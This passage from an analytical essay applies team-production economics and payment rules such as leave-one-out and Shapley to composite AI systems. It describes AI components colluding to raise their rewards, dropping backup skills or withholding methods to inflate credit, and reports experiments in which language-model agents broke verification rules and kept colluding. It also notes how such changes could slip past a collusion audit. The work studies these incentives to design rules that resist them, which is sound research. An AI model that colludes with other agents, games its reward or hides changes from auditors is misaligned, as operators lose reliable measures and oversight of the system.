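The solution is to pay out less than the full output when the team falls short. In the example, an owner could pay each member 0.8 if output reaches 2 and nothing otherwise. Effort costs each member 0.5, so both gain by working, and the owner keeps 0.4. Holmstrom concluded that running such schemes is an important role for an outside owner, and that it gives firms with an outside owner an advantage over partnerships that share all their output.

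However, the bonus creates a coordination problem of its own, because both members doing nothing is also an equilibrium. If one does nothing, the other would have to put in an effort of 2, at a cost of 2, to earn 0.8.

The pair with costs of 0.6 and 0.2 could balance its budget because each component either takes part or leaves. Neither can cut its contribution slightly at the other's expense, and a component that leaves reduces the output from 1 to 0 and so risks its whole share. *The O-ring theory* similarly argues that when a single failure ruins the result, workers cannot rely on others to make up for their own lack of effort, so there is no free-rider problem.

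An operator of AI components may also know more than Holmstrom's manager, because the operator can measure a component's contribution by running the system without it. When output is the sum of the components' efforts, leave-one-out payments give each component the full value of its work and still add up to the output. When the components are complements, payments that give each one the full value of its work cannot also add up to the output.

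Later work found other ways to balance the budget. *Joint Production in Teams* proves that this is usually possible if the manager observes enough separate measures of output. For five members who each make one choice, two measures are enough. *A New Solution for the Moral Hazard Problem in Team Production* proposes making teams compete, with the team that contributes least paying the team that contributes most. But when members have private information about their costs of effort, *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (Garicano, Meirowitz and Rayo, 2017) finds that the best outcome requires an outside party to absorb the imbalance.

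### Paying contributors from a fixed budget

Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Compensation Design*, study a platform that has a fixed budget B and does not know its contributors' costs. Each contributor decides whether to take part. If the group S does, a scaled version of the leave-one-out rule pays contributor i

B × [v(S) − v(S without i)] / v(S).

When components are substitutes, their marginal contributions add up to at most v(S), so the payments never exceed the budget B. But the formula pays B to each component of the complementary pair, for a total of twice the budget. The paper's main results therefore assume substitutes.

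Under that assumption, the rule always has a stable outcome if every contributor's cost is less than B. With cᵢ for the cost of contributor i, joining is profitable exactly when

(1 − cᵢ/B) × v(S with i) > v(S).

The product v(S) · ∏_{i∈S} (1 − cᵢ/B) increases each time a contributor makes a profitable decision to join or leave S. If contributors make such decisions one at a time, they must therefore eventually stop, although this can take exponentially many steps.

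The team's value at any such outcome is at least (1 − λ)/(2 − λ) of the best value that the budget could support, where λ is the highest individual cost as a fraction of the budget. If no cost is more than a tenth of the budget, the guarantee is 47%. The argument has three steps:

1. A contributor who stays out would add at most v(S) × (cᵢ/B)/(1 − λ), or it would have joined.
2. The costs of the best affordable group add up to at most B, so its missing members would together add at most v(S)/(1 − λ).
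3. The best value is therefore at most v(S) × [1 + 1/(1 − λ)], which rearranges to the guarantee.

Anagnostides and colleagues also prove that no rule without random choices can guarantee more than half if it ignores costs.

A rule that divides the budget in proportion to Shapley values may have no stable outcome at all, even for substitutes. The paper proves this with four contributors. In one version of the example, the budget is 1 and the costs are 0.250, 0.167, 0.200 and 0.333. Contributor 3 always wants to take part, but the other three keep joining and leaving:

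| Current team | Next change | Payment to that contributor if it takes part | Its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 2 joins | 0.173 | 0.167 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1 leaves | 0.244 | 0.250 |
| 2 and 3 | 4 joins | 0.342 | 0.333 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 2 leaves | 0.158 | 0.167 |
| 3 and 4 | 1 joins | 0.256 | 0.250 |
| 1, 3 and 4 | 4 leaves | 0.327 | 0.333 |

After the last step, the team is back to contributors 1 and 3. Each newcomer reduces another member's share to just below that member's cost. The gains are all below 0.01, so a small cost of joining or leaving would stop the cycle in this version. The result also matters less for contributors that learn by trial and error, because the paper proves the same lower bound on the team's average value under both rules if they are no-regret learners.

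The guarantee fails for complements, even if the operator can pay twice the budget. In the pair with costs of 0.6 and 0.2, a component that joins alone produces nothing and receives nothing, so both staying out is an equilibrium with a value of 0. The operator could prevent this by promising component 1 a payment of 0.7 whether or not component 2 joins, and component 2 a payment of 0.3 if both join. Component 1 would then join, and component 2 would have a reason to follow. Total payments would never exceed 1, but if component 2 did not join, the operator would pay 0.7 and receive no value.

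## Collusion, merging and copying under each rule

Under the leave-one-out rule, no component can raise its own reward by hurting the team, but two components acting together sometimes can. Collusion here means a joint change that raises the colluders' total reward without raising the team's score. Separate suppliers could agree on such a change, or a training method could produce one without any agreement.

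### How components can raise each other's rewards

Write G for the team's score and G₋ᵢ for its score without component i. Since i cannot affect G₋ᵢ, it can gain only by raising G. But i is still in the team when another component j is missing, so i's behaviour does affect G₋ⱼ. Together the two receive

(G − G₋ᵢ) + (G − G₋ⱼ) = 2G − G₋ᵢ − G₋ⱼ.

Each of the two components can raise the other's reward by becoming worse at working when the other is absent. If both do this and G stays the same, both gain.

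A shared reward rules out collusion altogether, because the pair receives 2G, which rises only if G does. The Shapley value rules out collusion by the whole team, since its payments always add up to the team's score. But some components can still collude to take credit from the rest.

### Dropping a backup skill

Suppose a team scores 1 if it completes both halves of a task, A and B. Two components can each do both halves, so they are duplicates and earn nothing under the leave-one-out rule. Now suppose each loses the ability to do a different half.

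| Component 1 can do | Component 2 can do | Team score | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Shared reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A and B | 1 | 0 and 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 and 1 |
| B | A and B | 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| B | A | 1 | 1 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 and 1 |

Component 1 drops A first. Component 2 can still do the whole task, so component 1's leave-one-out reward stays at 0. But component 1 can no longer do the task alone, so component 2's reward rises from 0 to 1. When component 2 then drops B, its own reward stays at 1 and component 1's rises from 0 to 1. The team still scores 1, but it now fails if either component breaks down.

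The Shapley value discourages both steps. The reward of the first component to drop a skill falls from 1/2 to 0, and the reward of the second falls from 1 to 1/2. A shared reward gives a component no reason either to drop a skill or to keep it, so it loses nothing if it accidentally forgets an unused skill.

Including breakdowns in training gives each component a reason to keep its skills. Suppose each component fails on 10% of runs, independently of the other:

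| Skills | Team score | Leave-one-out rewards |
|---|---|---|
| both keep both skills | 0.99 | 0.09 and 0.09 |
| component 1 drops A | 0.90 | 0 and 0.90 |
| component 2 also drops B | 0.81 | 0.81 and 0.81 |

Each drop now lowers the reward of the component that makes it by 0.09, the same as the fall in the team's score, but raises the other's reward by 0.81. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. Realistic breakdowns therefore deter a component acting alone but not a pair that can make a binding deal.

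In ordinary training, each component's reward affects only its own outputs. Component 1's update doesn't take into account how its change affects component 2, so training doesn't push the pair towards the deal. This holds even if one model plays both roles, provided each role's reward applies only to that role's outputs. The danger comes from training both components on the sum of their rewards. In the example with breakdowns, that sum rises from 0.18 to 1.62 while the team's score falls from 0.99 to 0.81.

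### Losing bidders who win for nothing

The Vickrey auction has the same weakness, because it leaves each bidder with a profit equal to its marginal contribution. Ausubel and Milgrom show this by changing their example of the two radio licences. Bidder 1 still wants only the pair and would pay $2 billion for it, but bidders 2 and 3 would now each pay only $0.5 billion for a single licence. If everyone bids honestly, bidder 1 wins both licences.

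But if bidders 2 and 3 each bid $2 billion, they win one licence each and pay nothing. The auction charges each winner for the value it takes from the others, as measured by their bids. Without bidder 2, the licences would be worth at most $2 billion to the others. With bidder 2, bidder 3's licence already counts as $2 billion, so bidder 2 seems to take nothing from the others. The same is true of bidder 3. Each gains $0.5 billion, but the licences create only $1 billion of real value instead of $2 billion.

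Neither bidder could gain by doing this alone. If only bidder 2 raised its bid, it would pay $1.5 billion for a licence worth $0.5 billion to it, and bidder 3 would win the other licence for nothing. Each false bid helps the other bidder, just as each dropped skill helps the other component.

Ausubel and Milgrom prove that losing bidders cannot gain from such a scheme if the goods are substitutes for every bidder, meaning that a higher price for one good never reduces demand for another. Bidder 1 violates this condition because it wants both licences or neither. If bidder 1 were instead willing to pay $1 billion for each licence separately, bidders 2 and 3 would each have to pay $1 billion, and the scheme would lose money.

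The theorem covers only losing bidders, and winners can collude even when the goods are substitutes. In another of the paper's examples, two bidders compete for two identical items. The first values one item at 12 and both at 13, and the second values one at 12 and both at 20. Each wins one item and pays what the other would have gained from a second, so the first pays 8 and the second pays 1. If both bid nothing for a second item, they would win the same items and pay nothing. This is much like dropping a backup skill, since each bidder gives up a bid that would not have won and so raises the other's profit.

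### Why no truthful rule stops every group

Green and Laffont (1979), in *On Coalition Incentive Compatibility*, asked whether a better payment rule could prevent collusion among people deciding on a public project. Each person states what the project is worth to them, and it goes ahead if the total is at least zero. They proved that if a rule always leads to the best decision and makes honesty each individual's best policy, some pair of people can manipulate it. The same is true for groups of three or any other fixed size, so a designer cannot make such a rule safe even against groups of one particular size.

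Their example has three people, who value the project at −3, 1 and 1. These values add up to −1, so the project should not go ahead. But if the two supporters each claim a value of 3, the total is 3 and the project goes ahead. Under the rule, people pay a tax only if their statement changed the decision. Without one supporter's statement, the total would still be 0, which is enough for approval, so neither supporter pays. Each supporter gains 1, and the opponent loses 3.

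Green and Laffont point out that an organiser who knows which people are colluding can treat each group as one person. An operator of AI components can similarly pay a group

v(N) − v(N without the whole group).

The pair that drops its backup skills then gains nothing, because its joint contribution is 1 with or without them. If training includes breakdowns, the pair loses by dropping the backups, because its joint contribution falls from 0.99 to 0.81. But the operator has to know which components belong to the group.

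Uncertainty about other people also limits collusion. If the opponent's value turned out to be −5, the two supporters would each pay a tax of 2 for a project worth 1 to each. In Green and Laffont's model, colluders do not know what others will say, and as the population grows, the chance that any group somewhat smaller than the square root of the population can gain more than a fixed amount per member approaches zero. This uncertainty probably protects a composite AI system less, since it usually has few components and they can adapt to each other over thousands of runs.

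### Merging, copying and splitting

Suppliers can also raise their payments by changing what counts as one component. In each case in the table, the team scores 1 before and after the change. Each payment shown is the total received by whoever makes the change. The last column uses the Banzhaf index, which gives every group equal weight.

| Change | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
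| Two retrievers that share a reasoner merge | 0 → 1 | 1/3 → 1/2 | 1/2 → 1/2 |
| One of two duplicates adds a copy of itself | 0 → 0 | 1/2 → 2/3 | 1/2 → 1/2 |
| One of two complements adds a copy of itself | 1 → 0 | 1/2 → 1/3 | 1/2 → 1/2 |
| One of two complements splits into two parts, both essential | 1 → 2 | 1/2 → 2/3 | 1/2 → 1/2 |

Under the leave-one-out rule, components i and j gain from merging by

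v(N without i) + v(N without j) − v(N) − v(N without i and j).

Two components gain from merging when they are substitutes, given the rest of the team, and lose when they are complements. The retrievers gain because an operator can do without either one but not without both. The loss to complements can discourage a useful merger. In Ausubel and Milgrom's version of the licence auction where bidders 2 and 3 really do value a licence at $2 billion each, they pay nothing as separate bidders but would pay $2 billion if they merged. They therefore have no reason to merge unless it creates more than $2 billion of extra value.

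Under the leave-one-out rule, copying a component never increases the copier's payment. However, if the supplier of an essential component adds a backup, the supplier's payment falls from 1 to 0, even though the system becomes more reliable. A rival could also eliminate that payment by submitting a copy of the component.

Splitting is profitable for essential components under both the leave-one-out rule and the Shapley value. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, give the Shapley example in the last row and use it to prove that no rule can both pay exact Shapley values to whatever names suppliers submit and stop suppliers from gaining by using extra names. In the complementary pair, a supplier that splits into k essential parts raises its Shapley payment from 1/2 to k/(k + 1). The first split gains 1/6 and the next 1/12, so a fee of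 0.1 per extra name would deter all but the first. Under the leave-one-out rule, every split adds 1 to the supplier's payment, which is the value of everything the system produces, so the fee would have to be at least that large.

### When merging pays under the Shapley value

A general condition for the Shapley value comes from Segal (2003), in *Collusion, Exclusion, and Inclusion in Random-Order Bargaining*. Two players gain by merging when the other players reduce the complementarity between them, and lose when the others increase it. In a team of three, the Shapley formula makes the gain for i and j exactly

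1/6 × (interaction of i and j without k − interaction of i and j with k),

where the interaction is the extra amount that i adds when j is present.

For the two retrievers, k is the reasoner. Their interaction is 0 without the reasoner and −1 with it. The reasoner therefore reduces their complementarity, and merging raises their combined reward from 1/3 to 1/2 in the table, a gain of 1/6.

Copying is a merger in reverse. A duplicate and its copy have an interaction of −1 when they are alone, but 0 when a rival duplicate is present, because then neither adds anything. Merging would reduce their combined reward by 1/6, so copying raises it by the same amount.

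Segal (2000), an earlier version of the paper, divides the profit from a merger into a part from exclusion, where one player contributes only once the other is present, and a part from inclusion, where one player's arrival also brings the other's contribution. The retrievers' whole gain comes from exclusion, so they can get it without merging. If retriever B works only when retriever A is present, their joint Shapley payment rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

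The retrievers can gain still more if each works only when the other does. All three components are then essential, so the retrievers together receive 2/3 under the Shapley value and 2 under the leave-one-out rule. The team's score does not change as long as both keep working. The retrievers can also gain by merging under the core, where they must receive nothing as separate components but can receive anything from 0 to 1 as a merged one.

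### Payment rules that resist copying

Copying is a particular concern in markets for training data because sellers can replicate data at no cost (Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar, 2018, *A Marketplace for Data*). A software supplier could similarly offer the same model under ten names.

Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, analysed copying among substitutes, assuming that a copy adds nothing to a group that already has the original. They proved that a player's total Shapley payment never falls as it adds copies, and that it approaches the player's solo value. In one of their examples, a player adds 3 by itself, 2 on average when one of two others is present, and 1 when both are, so its Shapley value is the average, 2. With one copy its total is 7/3, and with many copies it approaches 3. Only the first copy to arrive adds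 anything, but having more copies makes it more likely that one arrives early, when substitutes add the most.

In the same example, the Banzhaf total stays at 2 after the first copy, while the leave-one-out total falls from 1 to 0. If two players merge, the Banzhaf index gives the merged player exactly what the two received separately. Merging two players or splitting one into two therefore leaves their total payment unchanged, which is why the last column of the earlier table never changes. However, Banzhaf payments total 5/4 for the two retrievers and the reasoner, and 3/4 for three duplicates, although both teams score 1.

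Han and colleagues also propose a Robust Shapley value, which gives less weight to contributions to small groups. Its rewards never total more than the team's score, and a substitute never gains by making exact copies. Slightly altered copies can bring only a small gain, as long as each adds almost nothing once another copy is present.

These rules remove the profit from copying, but copying can still reduce an honest rival's reward. In the duplicate pair, each supplier starts with 1/2. If one adds a copy, its total under the Robust Shapley value falls to 1/3, the honest supplier's falls to 1/6, and the remaining half goes to nobody. The honest supplier would receive 1/3 under the ordinary Shapley value, so an attacker willing to accept a loss can do more damage under the robust rule.

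Another approach keeps the Shapley value but changes how the operator measures a group's value. *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) tested this with two suppliers of digit-recognition data. One had examples of 0 and 8. The other had 2 and 8, and submitted copies of its data under other names. When a group's value was its model's accuracy, the copier's total Shapley payment rose with each copy and the honest supplier's fell. With the paper's own value function, the copier gained nothing by copying.

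Burnat and Davidson instead group submissions that look alike, keep a standard version of each group's data, and calculate payments for the groups. On artificial classification tasks, suppliers who submitted duplicates and near-duplicates earned 1.74 times the honest amount under the ordinary Shapley value and 0.96 times with grouping.

Grouping by similarity cannot detect a supplier that splits its work into parts that do not resemble each other, so the operator needs other evidence, such as linked accounts. The guarantee also requires a division within each group that does not depend on how many names each supplier uses. If two suppliers offer identical components and one adds a copy under another name, all three components land in the same group, and an equal split among the three names would again give the copier 2/3. More generally, *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games*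 (2014) points out that the value function alone is not enough to analyse the use of false names, because it specifies what groups of existing players can achieve but not what parts of a player could do.

### When joint moves help the team

Changing behaviour together can also help a team escape a bad equilibrium. Suppose the old message format that the two components are stuck with scores only 0.01 instead of 0.5. Neither gains by switching alone, but if they switch together, each component's leave-one-out reward rises from 0.01 to 1.

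*Strong Price of Anarchy and Coalitional Dynamics* (Bachrach, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2018) studies strong equilibria, in which no group can make a joint change that benefits all its members. It assumes that payments add up to the total value and that an extra player never lowers that value. If each player also receives at least its marginal contribution, every strong equilibrium has at least half the best possible value. This holds even for complements, whose ordinary equilibria can be arbitrarily bad, as with the message formats.

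Their argument starts from a strong equilibrium and imagines everyone moving to the best plan:

1. At least one player would not gain from the move, or the whole group would make it. Call this player 1.
2. Let player 1 stay put and imagine the others moving. At least one of them would not gain either. Call this player 2, and continue until nobody is left.
3. Each player therefore already earns at least what it would earn in its own imagined move, and that is at least its marginal contribution there.
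4. Added together, these contributions are at least the best value minus the current value. Current payments add up to the current value, so the current value is at least half of the best.

For complements, the assumptions can conflict, because paying everyone their full marginal contribution may add up to more than the team produces. If each player receives at least a fraction γ of its marginal contribution, the guarantee becomes γ/(1 + γ). An equal split in the complementary pair gives each component half of its marginal contribution, so the guarantee is one third. Full leave-one-out payments in that pair are twice as large but create the same incentives, so the guarantee is again one third.

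A strong equilibrium may also not exist. For example, the pair that can drop backup skills has none when training includes breakdowns. If both keep their skills, they gain by dropping them together, but then either gains by relearning its skill. For such cases, Bachrach and colleagues analyse a process in which random groups, usually small ones, repeatedly choose whatever maximises their joint payment. If players receive their full marginal contributions and payments add up to the total value, this process reaches on average at least 1/(2Hₙ) of the best value in the long run, where Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. For nine players, the guarantee is about 18% of the best value.

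A designer can keep the benefit of joint moves without encouraging collusion by rewarding the group as a whole. Under a shared reward, or one based on the group's joint contribution, the pair still gains by switching to the better format but not by dropping its backups.

### Evidence from language-model agents

No published experiment appears to have tested whether language models trained on leave-one-out rewards learn to collude. Li and colleagues trained models on such rewards, as did Ben-Gal and Tong, but both reported results on accuracy and training noise, not on whether components lost the ability to replace each other. Recent experiments on collusion used other rewards.

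In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) had pairs of agents check each other's work on short programs. The rules allowed an agent to accept its partner's work only after seeing the complete log, but the log never fit in the messages the agents could send. An agent that followed the rules therefore had to reject everything. But each verdict earned 10 points if it matched whether the work was correct, and the work usually was correct. Cahyono counted an episode as collusive if both agents accepted.

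*PROVE* (2026), a paper on training agents not to do this, calculates the incentive. If the partner's work is correct with probability p, accepting it earns 10p points on average and rejecting it earns 10(1 − p). The untrained model solved about 86% of its tasks, so accepting earned about 8.6 points on average and rejecting about 1.4. The paper therefore describes the behaviour as a response to the reward, not a malfunction. The incentive differs from the one in leave-one-out schemes because each agent gains by accepting regardless of what its partner does. The experiments show that agents break a rule when the reward favours it, but they don't show that agents can find a deal in which each has to help the other.

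Cahyono's main finding is that collusion often continues after the reward for it stops. After a notice that rewards had stopped, both agents in a pair still accepted in 56% of episodes for GPT-6-Luna, 100% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 97% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. While the reward continued, replacing one agent did not reliably prevent collusion. It returned within five episodes in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. The agents had learned to collude from the record of earlier episodes, not from changes to their weights, and erasing both agents' memories ended the collusion every time. Fixing the cause by letting complete logs through also worked, and the colluding agents then accepted deliberately faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases.

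Components that had dropped backup skills during training would be harder to repair, because erasing their memory of past runs would not restore abilities missing from their weights. Changing to a shared reward would not help either if both components always worked during training, since the team would score 1 with or without the backups. If training included breakdowns, the team's score would rise from 0.81 to 0.90 when either component relearned its backup skill, so the shared reward would encourage relearning.

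Such a change would also be easy to miss. *Colosseum* (2026), a method for auditing collusion among language-model agents, measures how far a group's behaviour falls short of the best result for the shared goal. In the version without breakdowns, the shortfall is zero before and after the components drop their skills. To notice the change, an operator would also have to track the score with each component removed, which falls from 1 to 0.

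## What happens when a component can change the team it is compared with

Under the leave-one-out rule, a component acting alone cannot gain by hurting the team if the other components don't change. But over many rounds of training the others learn, and what they learn depends partly on that component's earlier outputs. The component can then lower its comparison score, which is the score the team would get without it, and unlike the colluding pairs, it needs no partner.

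### A planner that withholds its methods

Suppose a planner and a solver train together. The planner can explain its reasoning, so the solver gradually learns to plan for itself, or it can give bare instructions that teach the solver nothing. The planner alone scores 0 in both cases. The table shows the scores after training and the planner's reward under three rules.

| Planner's behaviour | Team score | Solver alone | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Shared reward |
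|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| teaches | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| withholds | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Only the shared reward favours teaching. Withholding lowers the team's score by 0.1 and the solver's solo score by 0.7, so the planner's leave-one-out reward rises by 0.6. The Shapley value averages that reward with the planner's solo score of 0, so withholding raises it by 0.3. In the core, the planner can receive at most 0.2 if it teaches and 0.8 if it withholds.

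This is a constructed example. It proves that the incentive can exist, but not that real components often face such a choice.

### When training would reward withholding

Whether a planner learns to withhold depends on how long a period its reward covers. Suppose training has two rounds. In the first round, the solver has not learned anything yet, so it scores 0.1 alone whatever the planner does.

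| Planner's behaviour | Team score, rounds 1 and 2 | Solver alone, rounds 1 and 2 | Leave-one-out, rounds 1 and 2 | Leave-one-out total | Shared total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| teaches | 0.95 and 1.00 | 0.10 and 0.80 | 0.85 and 0.20 | 1.05 | 1.95 |
| withholds | 0.90 and 0.90 | 0.10 and 0.10 | 0.80 and 0.80 | 1.60 | 1.80 |

In the first round, teaching earns 0.05 more than withholding under both rules. Ordinary reinforcement learning updates the planner on each round's reward separately, so it would reinforce teaching. The planner's reward falls in the second round, but these updates do not link that fall to what the planner wrote in the first round.

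The gradient guarantees of Ben-Gal and Tong and of Li and colleagues cover only this round-by-round case, not how one update changes later comparison scores. An ordinary update on a shared reward also does not account for these long-run effects. If teaching did not raise the first round's score, neither rule would reward the planner for teaching.

A planner can gain by withholding when rewards from many rounds count together. This can happen when an evolutionary method keeps the planners with the highest total reward, or when an outside supplier thinks ahead to next year's payments. In the two-round example, withholding earns the planner more in total once the second round counts for more than a twelfth as much as the first. Resampling gives the planner no long-run incentive either to withhold or to teach, because its credits average to zero in every round whichever the planner does.

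No one appears to have reported withholding in a trained language-model team. The closest evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who trained a thinker and a solver with leave-one-out credit for the thinker and then tested the solver alone on MATH500.

| Base model | Untrained pair | Trained pair | Trained solver alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 54.0% | 61.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.2% | 53.4% | 52.0% |
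| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.4% | 77.6% | 76.0% |

Each trained solver did better alone than the untrained pair had done together, so neither had become helpless without the other. But part of each solver's reward came from its solo score, which discourages dependence, and each figure comes from a single training run.

Li and colleagues take the drop when the thinker is removed as a sign that the solver uses the thinker's message, but a large drop could also mean that the solver never learned to work without it. In the constructed example, the drop is four times as large when the planner withholds.

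### Comparing with a team that never had the component

The direct fix is to train a second team that never includes the planner and use its score as the comparison. Suppose the solver in that team reaches 0.3. The planner then earns 0.7 for teaching and 0.6 for withholding, a difference of 0.1 that equals the difference in the team's score. The planner cannot change the 0.3 as long as the second solver shares no weights, memory or training data that the planner's outputs have influenced.

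Leave-one-out payments would need one extra training run per component, or nine for a team of nine. Exact Shapley values for the same team would need 510, because every smaller group would need its own run. Results also vary by chance between training runs, so an operator might have to repeat each run to get a reliable payment.

A designer who only needs a learning signal does not have to measure the 0.3. It is the same whether the planner teaches or withholds, so a shared reward gives the same preference without it. To reduce noise, the designer can save a copy of the solver before joint training and subtract that copy's score on each question. If the copy scores 0.1, teaching earns 0.9 and withholding earns 0.8. Teaching still ranks higher, as it should, but as payments both figures are 0.2 too high, because they credit the planner with what the solver would have learned anyway.

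Once the planner has taught the solver, keeping the planner adds 0.2 compared with removing it now, while having had it from the start added 0.7 compared with never having had it. An operator deciding whether to renew the contract of the planner's supplier needs the first number. But a supplier who expects the operator to use that number has a reason not to let the planner teach the solver.

### Managers who make themselves costly to replace

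Economists have studied the same problem in companies. Shleifer and Vishny (1989), in *Management Entrenchment*, analyse managers whose pay depends on how much more the company earns under them than under the best available replacement. Their simplest example is a secretary who designs a filing system nobody else can understand.

In their model, a manager invests an amount I of the company's money in a business that the manager runs better than a replacement would. The investment costs p per unit and brings in α·B(I), where α is the ability of whoever is in charge and B rises ever more slowly. The company does best when the last unit brings in exactly what it costs:

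α·B′(I) = p.

By the time the board negotiates the manager's pay, the company has already spent the money. The pay therefore depends only on the gap in earnings,

(α − α of the replacement) · B(I),

which keeps growing with I. Shleifer and Vishny prove that a manager who owns only a small part of the company invests too much.

For example, let p = 1 and B(I) = 2√I, with an ability of 1 for the manager and 0.5 for the replacement. The most profitable investment is 1, which brings in 2 and leaves a profit of 1. If the manager owns 20% of the company and receives half of the earnings gap as pay, the manager does best by investing 4. The manager's pay doubles from 0.5 to 1, but the investment brings in 4 and costs 4, leaving no profit.

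Owning shares in the company works like a shared reward, and pay based on the gap works like leave-one-out credit. Mixing the two can help, but in the planner example, teaching is better only when the shared team score has more than 6/7 (about 86%) of the weight and the leave-one-out reward has the rest.

Another of their remedies is generous severance pay, which reduces what a manager loses by becoming replaceable. An operator could similarly pay the planner's supplier a bonus when the solver learns to work alone. With leave-one-out payments, the bonus would have to exceed 0.6.

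The comparison with managers is limited because managers plan ahead and an ordinary training update does not. The evidence about managers is also indirect. Shleifer and Vishny cite studies in which companies often lose market value when they announce an acquisition, as the model predicts, but they concede that managers may make such acquisitions simply because they enjoy them.

### Paying for lasting effects when they occur

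Bergemann and Välimäki (2010), in *The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism*, extend marginal-contribution payments to decisions that unfold over many periods. Let W₋ᵢ be the best total that the others can expect from some point on without participant i, and let δ be the weight on next period's results relative to this period's. The contribution of i in the current period is

(everyone's value now) − (the others' value now if i were absent) + δ · [W₋ᵢ after today's decision − W₋ᵢ after the decision without i].

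The bracketed term raises or lowers i's reward according to how its presence today changes what the others can achieve later without it. An ordinary leave-one-out reward omits this term.

One of the paper's examples is a machine that can complete one job per period. Suppose three people have jobs worth 10, 6 and 2, and each period of delay reduces a job's value by 10%. In an auction for a single use of the machine, the first person would pay 6, the value of the job that is displaced. When the machine can be used every period, the first person's job only delays the other two by one period. This reduces their combined value from 7.8 to 7.02, so the first person pays 0.78.

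The same formula fixes the two-round planner example. If both rounds count equally and the solver would have stayed at 0.1 without the planner, teaching earns the planner 1.75: 0.85 in the first round, 0.7 for the improvement in the solver's solo score, and 0.2 in the second round. Withholding earns it 0.8 in each round, or 1.6 in total. The difference of 0.15 equals the difference in the team's total score.

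The planner would also earn a total of 1.75 if it were compared with a solver trained separately, since 1.95 − 0.2 = 1.75. The formula therefore changes the timing of the planner's credit for teaching, but someone still has to find out how the solver would have developed alone.

Bergemann and Välimäki prove that their payments make honest reporting each participant's best policy at every stage, if the others are honest too. The proof assumes that participants only report private information, that this information is statistically independent across participants, and that a central organiser makes the decisions. It therefore doesn't cover a component that quietly writes less helpful messages. Composite AI systems can use the same payment formula, but without the guarantee that honesty is the best policy.

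The problem can also arise within one long task. Agogino and Tumer, in *Unifying Temporal and Structural Credit Assignment Problems*, treat each step of a single agent's task as a separate component. Removing a step ends the task there, so a step's difference reward is everything the agent earns from that step onwards. They show that a reward based only on what is known at that step can reduce to the immediate reward, which ignores later consequences.

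When there are several agents, removing one agent's step does not end the task for the others. Agogino and Tumer left that case to later research. Suppose a comparison run removes the planner at step 10 but keeps the shared notes it wrote in steps 1 to 9. The planner can then earn more credit at step 10 by writing poor notes in the earlier steps. To prevent this, the comparison run has to start before the planner's first message.

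### Errors in the comparison run

A comparison score can also mislead when no component has a reason to distort it. A solver that has always trained with a plan may do badly without one only because the situation is unfamiliar. In their C3 paper, Chen and colleagues prove a lower limit on this unfamiliarity for systems where later components read the deleted message word for word. If the planner leaves its message blank in 1% of normal runs, deleting the message changes what the solver sees by at least 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. This change can bias the measured contribution, and more reruns do not reduce the bias because they only average out random variation.

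Suppose a planner and a solver together solve 80% of problems. The solver alone solves 60% with a prompt written for working alone, but only 30% when its usual prompt has a blank where the plan should be. The planner's contribution is either 20 or 50 percentage points, depending on how the engineer removes the planner. Rewarding the solver partly for its solo answers, as Li and colleagues do, helps it stay able to work alone, but uses part of its training on a task that the real system never performs.

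A component's measured contribution can also rise because its teammates have become worse at working without it. If the team's score rises from 0.6 to 0.7 while the solver's solo score falls from 0.5 to 0.3, the planner's leave-one-out value rises from 0.1 to 0.4. The solver's decline accounts for 0.2 of that 0.3 increase.

A list of the remaining components does not fully define the comparison team. Jiang and colleagues point out that the same group can perform differently in a different order or under different routing rules. If an orchestrator responds to a missing checker by asking the writer for a second draft, the comparison measures the checker's value relative to a second draft. Zhang notes that changing the model that continues the run also changes what is measured.

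Even an exact repeat of a run can give a different result. In *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, Matteson (2026) measured this for the credit given to single tokens, the word fragments that language models write. At points in a maths solution where the model gave two tokens nearly equal probability, Matteson tried each one and let the model finish, usually several times. The credit was the difference between the two success rates. Two runs with identical inputs and random seeds differed on whether the credit was positive, negative or zero in 9% to 23% of cases, excluding those where every run gave zero. Restarting from the written text, as most replay methods do, added 14 to 28 percentage points to this rate compared with resuming from the model's stored internal state.

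The runs disagreed because the computer's rounding depends on how the software groups requests. When Matteson switched to software without this dependence, all the runs agreed exactly. Most of the disagreements were changes to or from zero, and the errors appeared to average out, so they should do little harm to training that averages over many examples.

Choosing items by their credit is less reliable. Matteson selected the tokens whose credit passed a fixed threshold and measured overlap as the share of tokens chosen in either of two selections that appeared in both. Restarting from text gave an overlap of 34% to 90% with the original selection, compared with 63% to 96% for an identical repeat. The experiment did not measure whole components, whose removal may have larger and steadier effects. An operator who plans to drop components below a credit threshold can first repeat the measurement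 to see whether the same ones fall below it.
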